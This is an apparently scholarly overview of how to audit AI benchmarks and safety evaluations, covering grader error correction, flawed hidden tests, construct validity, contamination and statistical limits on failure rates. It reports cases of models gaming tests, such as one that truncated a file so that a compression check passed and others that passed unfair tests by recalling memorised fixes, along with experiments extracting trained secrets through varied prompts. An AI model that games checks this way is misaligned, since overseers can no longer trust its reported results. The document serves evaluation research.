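Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 400 programming questions. The auditor submits 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones to the grader. It rejects 6 of the correct answers, a false-rejection rate of 12%, and accepts 2 of the wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 4%. These samples are small, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 24% for false rejection and from about 1% to 14% for false acceptance.

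Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *r* the false-rejection rate and *a* the false-acceptance rate. The observed score includes the correct answers that the grader accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

observed score = θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a*

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (observed score − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*) = (0.60 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.04) ≈ 0.67

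The model's true score is therefore about 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only if the true score is 25%. The uncorrected score is too high for models below that and too low for models above it, so the differences between models look smaller than they are.

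The corrected score is less precise because the error rates are estimates too. In the invented case, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from about 58% to 78%, compared with 55% to 65% for the raw score. Even an unlimited number of test questions would leave an interval about 16 points wide. The auditor can narrow it further only by submitting more prepared answers, mostly correct ones, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-rejection rate.

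In the invented refusal test, a false acceptance is a harmful reply counted as a refusal. If the grader labelled every real refusal correctly but counted half of the harmful replies as refusals, the 12 non-refusals it found would imply about 24 in total, and the corrected refusal rate would be 94%.

The correction can also produce an impossible result. If the refusal grader failed to recognise 12% of the auditor's prepared refusals, a model that always refused would be expected to score 88%. A reported score of 97% would then be corrected to more than 100%, which would suggest that the prepared refusals were harder to recognise than the model's own.

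### Why error rates may not carry over between models

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the prepared answers contain a different share of correct answers than the test answers do. This holds only if the grader's verdict depends solely on whether an answer is right. The condition fails if the grader is less accurate on one model's style of writing.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which correcting for the grader's errors made the estimate worse. A language model graded the answers of two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

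The reason is the formula's denominator, 1 − *r* − *a*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. A different method, which used people's labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

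An auditor should therefore have people label a sample of the audited system's own answers and check whether the grader makes the same errors on them as on the prepared answers. If the denominator is close to zero, the auditor needs a better grader, because Fiedler found no method that fully repaired the scores.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

A grader may reject a correct answer because it enforces a requirement that was not in the task. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RELIC* that a benchmark may keep its test cases secret but should state everything the task requires. Suppose a program has to read any valid file in two common data formats, JSON and CSV. The grader can test it with hidden files in those formats but should not also require it to read YAML.

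The YAML case is a real one from CooperBench, a test in which AI agents add pairs of features to existing software. In another CooperBench task, a parameter is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the hidden tests.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar case. The task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show the types written in the code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A programmer could make the diagrams show the types correctly but give the function another name, and the tests would fail with an import error before checking any diagrams.

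When a task's tests check for a requirement that its instructions omit, benchmark maintainers can state the requirement or remove it from the tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes a revision of Terminal-Bench, found mismatches between instructions and tests in 16 of the 28 revised tasks. The revision usually relaxed the test, because stating what the grader checks for gives away part of the solution.

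Deleting flawed tasks is riskier, especially when the people deleting them have a system in the comparison. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 pairs while evaluating their own system. On the 616 pairs for which their system had official results, it passed 63.0% and a rival passed 63.5%. After the exclusions, their system led 79.1% to 74.4%. They applied the same exclusions to both systems and published the reasons, but someone with no stake in the ranking should make such decisions, before seeing which system the exclusions favour.

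### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The `get_annotation` case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI audited the 138 that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem.

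They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked functions that the description did not ask for. For example, one description covered only one of three faults that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

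The 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, which would be the overall rate only if the other 362 had no flaws. The selection also favoured overly strict tests. A test that accepts bad solutions makes a problem easier to pass, so o3 would probably have solved the problem consistently, and it would have been left out of the audit.

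OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. A model that has seen the original fix can therefore pass an unfair test by reproducing the required name from memory.

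OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews examined those in depth. In one, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some flaws.

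A "broken" task can sometimes still be passed. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common issue the engineers reported was tests that check too little, which leaves about 25% with other flaws. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Either models passed some of those tasks by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement, or the engineers were too strict in judging tasks to be flawed.

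### What an outsider could have found

An auditor who could only submit solutions would have detected many of these flaws but could not always have explained them.

| Flaw | What submitting solutions can show | What requires reading the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce an unstated detail | A correct solution written in another way fails | Which detail the tests enforce |
| Tests check functions that the task omits | A solution that does everything the task asks fails | Which extra functions the tests check |
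| Tests check too little | A deliberately incomplete solution passes | What else the tests leave unchecked |
| The description contradicts the tests | A solution that follows the description fails | Where the two conflict |

In three of the four rows, the auditor sees the same result, a good solution that fails. An error message can help, as the one for `get_annotation` does by naming the missing function. Without a message, the auditor might suspect the solution instead. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its graders, 24 of which rejected correct work, and in all but one case the developers had first blamed the model. The paper recommends investigating the grader when several separately written programs agree with one another but not with the grader. Such agreement doesn't prove the grader wrong, since Knight and Leveson's programmers made the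 same mistakes independently.

Finding the signs of memorised solutions required only queries to the models and copies of the original fixes to compare with their replies.

Tests that check too little may be the larger problem. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. An AI agent read each task, looked for requirements that the solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the examined solution failed it, and a second agent confirmed that the task required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing solutions were wrong.

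In one task, a program had to produce a smaller compressed file than before, and the official test compared only the files' lengths. The model cut the end off a valid file, which made it shorter but unreadable. An auditor could have found this weakness by submitting a truncated file as a known-wrong answer.

Removing the refuted solutions lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The new score is only partly corrected, because Yao and colleagues looked just for solutions that had passed wrongly. Any correct solutions that the official tests rejected still count as failures.

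### Automated audits and rankings

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to read the instructions, tests and answer keys of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent had to imagine giving five experienced developers only the instructions, and judge whether most could produce a solution that the tests would accept. It reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Safety benchmarks varied widely, with a rate of 3% in SAGE-Eval and 99% in PrefCleanBench.

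These rates depend on the auditor's standard. For SWE-Bench Pro, the agent reported major issues in 85 tasks and only minor ones in another 142, while OpenAI's two reviews counted 200 and 249 broken tasks. When people checked 56 of the agent's major findings across 12 benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks flagged by a second audit, which also used records of agents' attempts. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. The two had started only 2 points apart, or ten problems out of 500, so a small change could reverse their order. When the researchers removed only tasks with major issues, most systems moved by two places or fewer. The scores changed more than the order did, and removing every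 flagged task raised the top 15 systems' scores by about 11 to 13 points.

### When graders define "unsafe" differently

A known-answer test requires agreement on which answers are right. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) show in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that safety evaluations often lack this agreement. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, separated each one's prompts from its scorer, and tried all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same stored reply.

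Changing the scorer moved the share of replies judged unsafe more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

Scorers can define an unsafe reply very differently. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer judged 97.4% of the replies to its own prompts unsafe, because it counted almost any answer. On the same replies, the StrongREJECT scorer gave about 45%, and the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, gave about 12%. Each scorer could still be applying its own definition correctly.

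The choice also affected the ranking of models, mostly in the middle of the table. The safest and least safe models stayed near their ends, while one model tuned for finance moved across nine places. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, where a reply may discuss a harmful practice without helping anyone carry it out.

For the invented refusal test, the auditor can submit replies that decline the request but then explain the subject in general terms. The verdicts would show which of these replies the grader counts as refusals, and the auditor could compare them with the developer's written rule. If the developer releases the 400 stored replies, the auditor can also run a second published scorer on them and report both rates.

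## Judging whether the score measures what it is said to measure

An evaluation can have a complete specification, conforming code and an accurate grader, and still measure the wrong thing. MMMU-Pro, for example, asks questions about images, each with ten possible answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the images or questions, and it scored 51%. A good score on MMMU-Pro may therefore reflect little understanding of images. A faithful rebuild of the evaluation would not reveal this flaw, because it would use the same questions and options.

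This is a failure of construct validity. Consistent scores don't rule it out, because a benchmark can produce them "while systematically under-covering the target construct" (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). An auditor can test a grader against known answers but can't test construct validity that way, because nobody can observe "reasoning" or "safety" directly. An outsider can make only partial checks, which are better at exposing a bad evaluation than at confirming a good one.

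### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

A paper that introduces a benchmark should explain why the benchmark's score means what the paper says it means. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how often such papers do this. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

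Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. So only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the articles.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted a paper even if its authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figure therefore shows how many papers addressed validity, and the share of benchmarks that are valid could be much smaller.

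These counts depend on judgement. For 46 articles that two reviewers coded separately, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it would have missed a developer's own refusal test, such as the invented one.

### Comparing the content with the claim

An auditor who can see the test items can list the skills they require and compare them with the ability the test is said to measure. Bean and colleagues do this for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Its creators present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and all are at grade-school level. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but want more support for any claim about logical reasoning in general.

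Where the items come from also affects what the score measures. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar items until it scores 90%, then asking what it still could not do. PostTrainBench, for example, gives an AI agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model, and people read its scores as progress towards AI that improves itself. With so little computing power, the most promising strategy is to train the small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, which the two best systems in mid-2026 did in most runs. A laboratory working on the world's strongest model would have no stronger one to copy,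 so the score is weak evidence of progress towards self-improvement. An outsider could have predicted this problem from the time limit and hardware in the specification.

If the items leave out an important part of the ability, the score doesn't support the broad claim, though it may support a narrower one. Even if the items seem to cover every part, it may be possible to solve them without using the ability.

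### Shortcut baselines

A shortcut baseline measures how well a system can score without the ability the test is meant to measure. For multiple-choice tests, the usual baseline gives the system the answer options without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer this way, then tested it on items it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Score without the question |
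|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Part of each score comes from lucky guesses. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong answers. A model that could identify the answer to 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions and guessed the rest would score about 41%. The extra options lowered the score from guessing but made the right answers easier to tell apart from the wrong ones.

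A high baseline shows that a good score doesn't require answering the questions. It doesn't prove that any particular model took the shortcut, since a model that can see the question may answer it. Even success without the question isn't always a shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) points out that a model may work out the missing question and then solve it. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink container, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* separates the two by having models state the question they inferred, and flags an item only if they answer correctly but infer the wrong question.

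A low baseline shows only that one method found no shortcut. GoldenSwag was built from items in an older test, HellaSwag, partly to remove such shortcuts, and models that were only prompted with the options did score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag without the questions, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

### Comparing the score with other measures

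Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, dropped eight with unreliable or tightly bunched scores, and calculated how closely each pair agreed in ranking the models.

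Benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning correlated well with other benchmarks of the same ability, but often just as well with benchmarks of different abilities. Pairs of safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property, either refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero.

The method can also reveal problems with a single benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial model releases often report no other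 measure of bias.

Weak agreement between two tests shows that they aren't interchangeable, but not which, if either, is faulty. Two tests of "bias" may both be sound if the word covers several separate tendencies. Strong agreement is also ambiguous, because tests may agree for reasons unrelated to the ability. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

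Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran a similar check on ten categories of harm. A category passed if different benchmarks ranked models more similarly on that category than a single benchmark ranked them across categories. Only four categories passed, all narrowly. In three others, including privacy, a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the kind of harm.

An outsider needs scores from many models for these comparisons, because one model's score can't be correlated with anything. Desai and colleagues published their results item by item, so an auditor could run a new test on some of the same models.

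### Audits that alter the items

Some auditors edit a benchmark's items and check whether the score changes. It should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and should usually change when the edit alters the feature the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang argue that such audits are fragile. They audited five safety benchmarks on two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the faults in their own work.

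| Class of failure | How it appeared in their audit |
|---|---|
| An edit never reaches the scorer | One formatting change left every TruthfulQA and BBQ prompt exactly as it was |
| The rule for reading answers distorts the result | The rule could read only 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA answers and marked the rest wrong |
| The scoring departs from the benchmark's method | Mistral's 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs looked very fair but meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype |
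| The statistics ignore pairing | An earlier analysis resampled original and edited items separately, which distorted its margins of error |
| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | Qwen's BBQ answers did not change with the demographic group, which could mean a fair model or a broken test |

A reader of the published numbers would have seen none of these faults. Li and colleagues introduced one while repairing another, and found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities behind the scores.

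They propose a gate of six checks:

1. The edits reach the scorer, and it can read the answers.
2. The model beats a trivial baseline on the unedited items.
3. Surface edits move the score enough to serve as a comparison.
4. The statistics keep each edited item paired with its original.
5. The audit discloses whether the benchmark's answers are supposed to change.
6. Each repair to the scoring has a test that would catch the old bug.

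Of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check and two counted as exploratory. None could have been confirmed, because the last two checks had only been proposed, so the lack of confirmed results is not evidence about the quality of the five benchmarks. The study used two small models, 200 items per benchmark and a single random seed, which is enough to show that these failures happen but not to estimate how common they are.

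### Contamination

Contamination is a model's prior exposure to the test items, usually in training. It lets a model score well from memory. An auditor who can only query the model can find evidence of contamination but can't rule it out, because that would require checking the training data.

The clearest evidence that a model has seen a test problem is verbatim recall, as when OpenAI found that models could reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. In a common test for recall, the auditor gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) checked this test for false alarms by giving seven open models 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. When given the first 40% or 60% of the text, no model completed any problem exactly. When given 80%, the models completed 8.6%, because the missing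 part was often just a stock ending such as "Find m+n". Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Exact completion is therefore strong evidence of exposure only when the missing passage is long.

A model's failure to recall test problems proves much less than its success would. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a public test, when given the first 60% of the text. Anand tested a model that another developer had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and it completed only 2.6%, even though any exposure of the first model is part of its history. Anand suggests that the second model may have lost the recall but kept the benefit of the exposure. The earlier studies behind that suggestion did not cover models made in this way, so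 Anand says the result is consistent with the recall test missing exposure but does not prove that it did.

Auditors can also compare scores on the original items with scores on reworded ones, on the theory that a model that memorised the originals will do worse on the new versions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested this theory by training four small models on 100 GSM8K problems. It repeated the training four times per model and measured the gain in accuracy relative to 100 problems the models had not been trained on.

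| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewordings | Difference an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.5 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 points | 36.1 points | 9.9 points |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 points | 21.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Average | 25.2 points | 19.2 points | 6.0 points |

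On average, 76% of the gain from the leaks carried over to the rewordings, and the comparison cannot detect that part. The 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%, so the data are compatible with the method missing a leak completely. The leaks were concentrated and the models were small, so the share could be quite different in a large commercial model.

Statistical detectors look for subtler traces in the probabilities that a model gives to each token, but many providers don't reveal these probabilities. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detectors on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). In one experiment, a detector called CoDeC flagged every dataset, whether or not the model had trained on it, and so was right half the time. Another detector wrongly flagged the OLMo 2 models as having trained on parts of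 two benchmarks, probably because ordinary differences between two sets of questions triggered it. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that detection can't yet replace open records of the training data.

### What refusing 400 requests says about safety

Suppose the invented developer releases its 400 requests, and each is a single English message that openly asks for something harmful. (The results are invented too.) The content of the requests rules out a broad conclusion, because none of them hides its purpose, spreads a project over several messages or gives the model tools to act with. The 388 refusals therefore don't show how the model would respond in those situations.

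A model could score 100% simply by refusing everything. The auditor therefore writes 400 harmless requests with similar vocabulary to the harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. If the model refuses 240 of them, its 97.0% score partly reflects a general reluctance to answer. This worry is realistic, because Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of excessive refusal. If the model answers nearly all the harmless requests, the auditor can reject that explanation, but the model may still be reacting to alarming words, which the auditor could test with a harmful request in innocent language.

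If the 400 requests came from a public list, the developer may have trained the model to refuse them. If the model could complete a request word for word, that would show it had seen the request, but not that it had been trained to refuse it. The auditor can write new requests about the same harms instead of rewording the old ones. A refusal rate of 80% on the new requests would refute the claim that 97% is typical for requests of that kind. A rate of 97% would support the claim for the new requests too, but it wouldn't show what was in the training data.

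The percentage also doesn't reflect how much harm each failure could do. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. The model might have answered the 12 requests it did not refuse with 12 rude jokes, or with 11 rude jokes and a working recipe for a nerve agent, and the developer would report 97.0% in both cases.

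## Querying the audited system and bounding what was not seen

An auditor who trusts the grader can send the system new inputs and count the failures, meaning outputs that break a stated requirement. If there are none, the auditor still has to decide what to say about untested inputs. We assume for now that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

### Certifying that a system never fails

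Suppose the auditor has a list of *N* inputs, the system always gives the same reply to the same input, and the replies are the auditor's only information. Certifying that the system never fails on the list then takes all *N* queries. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose the auditor stops early, having seen no failures.
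2. At least one input is still untested.
3. A system that fails only on that input would have given the same replies as a system that never fails.
4. The auditor can't tell which of the two systems gave the replies, so a certificate could be wrong.

The proof works however the auditor picks the inputs, so a cleverer choice can't save even one query.

An auditor who accepts some risk of error can query a random sample instead. If *w* of the *N* inputs cause failures and the auditor tries *B* different inputs, the chance of missing every failure is

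C(*N* − *w*, *B*) / C(*N*, *B*)

where C(*N*, *B*) is the number of ways to choose *B* inputs from *N*. The numerator counts the choices that avoid all the failures. Suppose that *N* = 10,000, *w* = 10 and *B* = 1,000. Each failing input has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all ten stay out is close to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The auditor would need about 2,600 queries to bring that below 5%. If only one input failed, it would take 9,500.

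Feng and Stiller measured how often such misses happen. They trained two open models to store made-up 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them. For each secret, they ran all 4,096 prompts that could be made by combining eight options for each of four parts of a request. Of 48 pairings of a secret with a trained model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of those 30 pairings. Most of the misses come from 13 pairings with seven or fewer leaking prompts.

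Choosing prompts that resembled earlier leaks found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. But it missed leaking pairings entirely about as often as random choice did (43%), because it can't guide the search until it finds a first leak. This method therefore does little to help an auditor learn whether a system leaks at all.

Even a complete check covers only the prompts on its list, sent under the conditions tested. When Feng and Stiller sent the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairings leaked instead of 30. A separate automated search, which wrote its own prompts, extracted a secret from a pairing that had passed all 4,096 prompts sent singly. No auditor could extend the list to everything a user might type, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

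### The rule of three

For a space that large, an auditor can still put a limit on the failure *rate*, the chance *p* that a randomly drawn request leads to a failure. If the draws are independent, the chance of *n* queries without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If 300 random queries produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The confidence describes the method. A system that failed on 1% of requests would produce no failures in 300 queries about 5% of the time.

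*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. The first four rows of this table use Kaur's figures, and the last row follows from the same formula.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean random queries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

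Three million queries would take five weeks at one query per second, and a single failure would mean the run was no longer failure-free. The largest of the eight evaluation sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The more people use the system, the lower the limit needs to be. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. A service that answers 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million would produce about 100 failures a day.

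Medical researchers use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were, and the same question applies to a grader. If the grader recognises only half of the failures, 300 queries with no recorded failure put the true failure rate below 2% instead of 1%.

### What counts as one query

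The rule of three treats each query as an independent draw, but many benchmarks consist of variations on a smaller number of requests. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur suggests dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. For example, 300 prompts in 12 groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, carry roughly as much information as 88 independent prompts, which raises the limit from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur describes this as an approximation and recommends calculating the reported interval with a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

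Repeated replies to one prompt are a different case, because a language model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that, with 100 runs of each prompt and setting, about 5.5% of runs failed even at temperature zero. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 replies on 92.5% of the prompts. But agreement with the majority may be the wrong target for a safety audit, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer in 2 of 20 attempts counts as safe by majority, even though one in ten users who send it would receive a harmful answer.

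Whether to repeat prompts depends on the claim. An auditor estimating an average rate over many requests learns more from one reply to each of 400 requests than from four replies to each of 100. To test a claim that a particular request *never* gets a harmful answer, the auditor has to repeat that request, and the rule of three applies to the repeats.

A published result can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful.

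### Random requests and chosen attacks

A limit on the failure rate based on random queries applies only to the population the queries were drawn from. A system could pass all 300 requests that an auditor draws from a file of English chat messages and still fail on most requests in Welsh. Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking two populations, finding no failures in a sample from one places no limit on the failure rate in the other.

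Kaur also compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This difference from ordinary use is expected, because the prompts were written to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A failure rate on such a benchmark is therefore not the rate for ordinary users, and no one can show that it is the rate for attackers.

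Auditors often choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. This is a good way to find failures, and each confirmed failure proves that the system can fail. But if an expert gets harmful answers in 40 of 100 attempts, the 40% describes only that expert's attempts, and a more skilful expert would get a different rate.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100, according to Kaur. How informative that trial is depends on how often the same attack works against safe and unsafe systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. Failure is then nine times as likely against the safe system as against the unsafe one. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, its failure would not help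 the auditor tell which kind of system it was.

The auditor can estimate the first of these rates with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish their attacks' success rates on them. Without that figure, "our experts found nothing" could mean that the system is robust or that the experts' methods don't work.

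### The audit as a hypothesis test

An auditor who has counted failures still needs a rule for turning the count into a verdict. Cen and Alur express a requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, and the system complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If a system may fail on at most 4% of requests, *g*(*f*) is its true failure rate minus 4%. The auditor can start from either of two null hypotheses:

- presumption of compliance: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0
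- presumption of non-compliance: *g*(*f*) > 0

Presuming compliance puts the burden of proof on the auditor, and presuming non-compliance puts it on the developer.

If the auditor presumes compliance, a false positive in either test means failing a system that complies, and a false negative means passing one that doesn't. The auditor sets the acceptable chance of a false positive in advance, often at 5%, and then uses the rule that catches the most non-compliant systems within that limit.

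The invented refusal test shows how much the presumption matters. Suppose its 400 requests were a random sample of the requests people will send, and a regulator allows a failure rate of 4%. With a 5% limit on false positives, the verdicts are as follows.

| Failures in 400 requests | Verdict if the auditor presumes compliance | Verdict if the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Compliant | Compliant |
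| 10 to 23 | Compliant | Non-compliant |
| 24 or more | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |

The model failed on 12 requests, an observed rate of 3%, which is below the limit. But a system with a true rate of 4% would produce 12 or fewer failures about 19% of the time, which is too often for the developer to have proved compliance. The auditor has no evidence of a violation either. The model therefore passes if it is presumed compliant and fails if it is presumed noncompliant. An audit report should state the presumption and the count along with the verdict, because readers can't infer them from the verdict alone.

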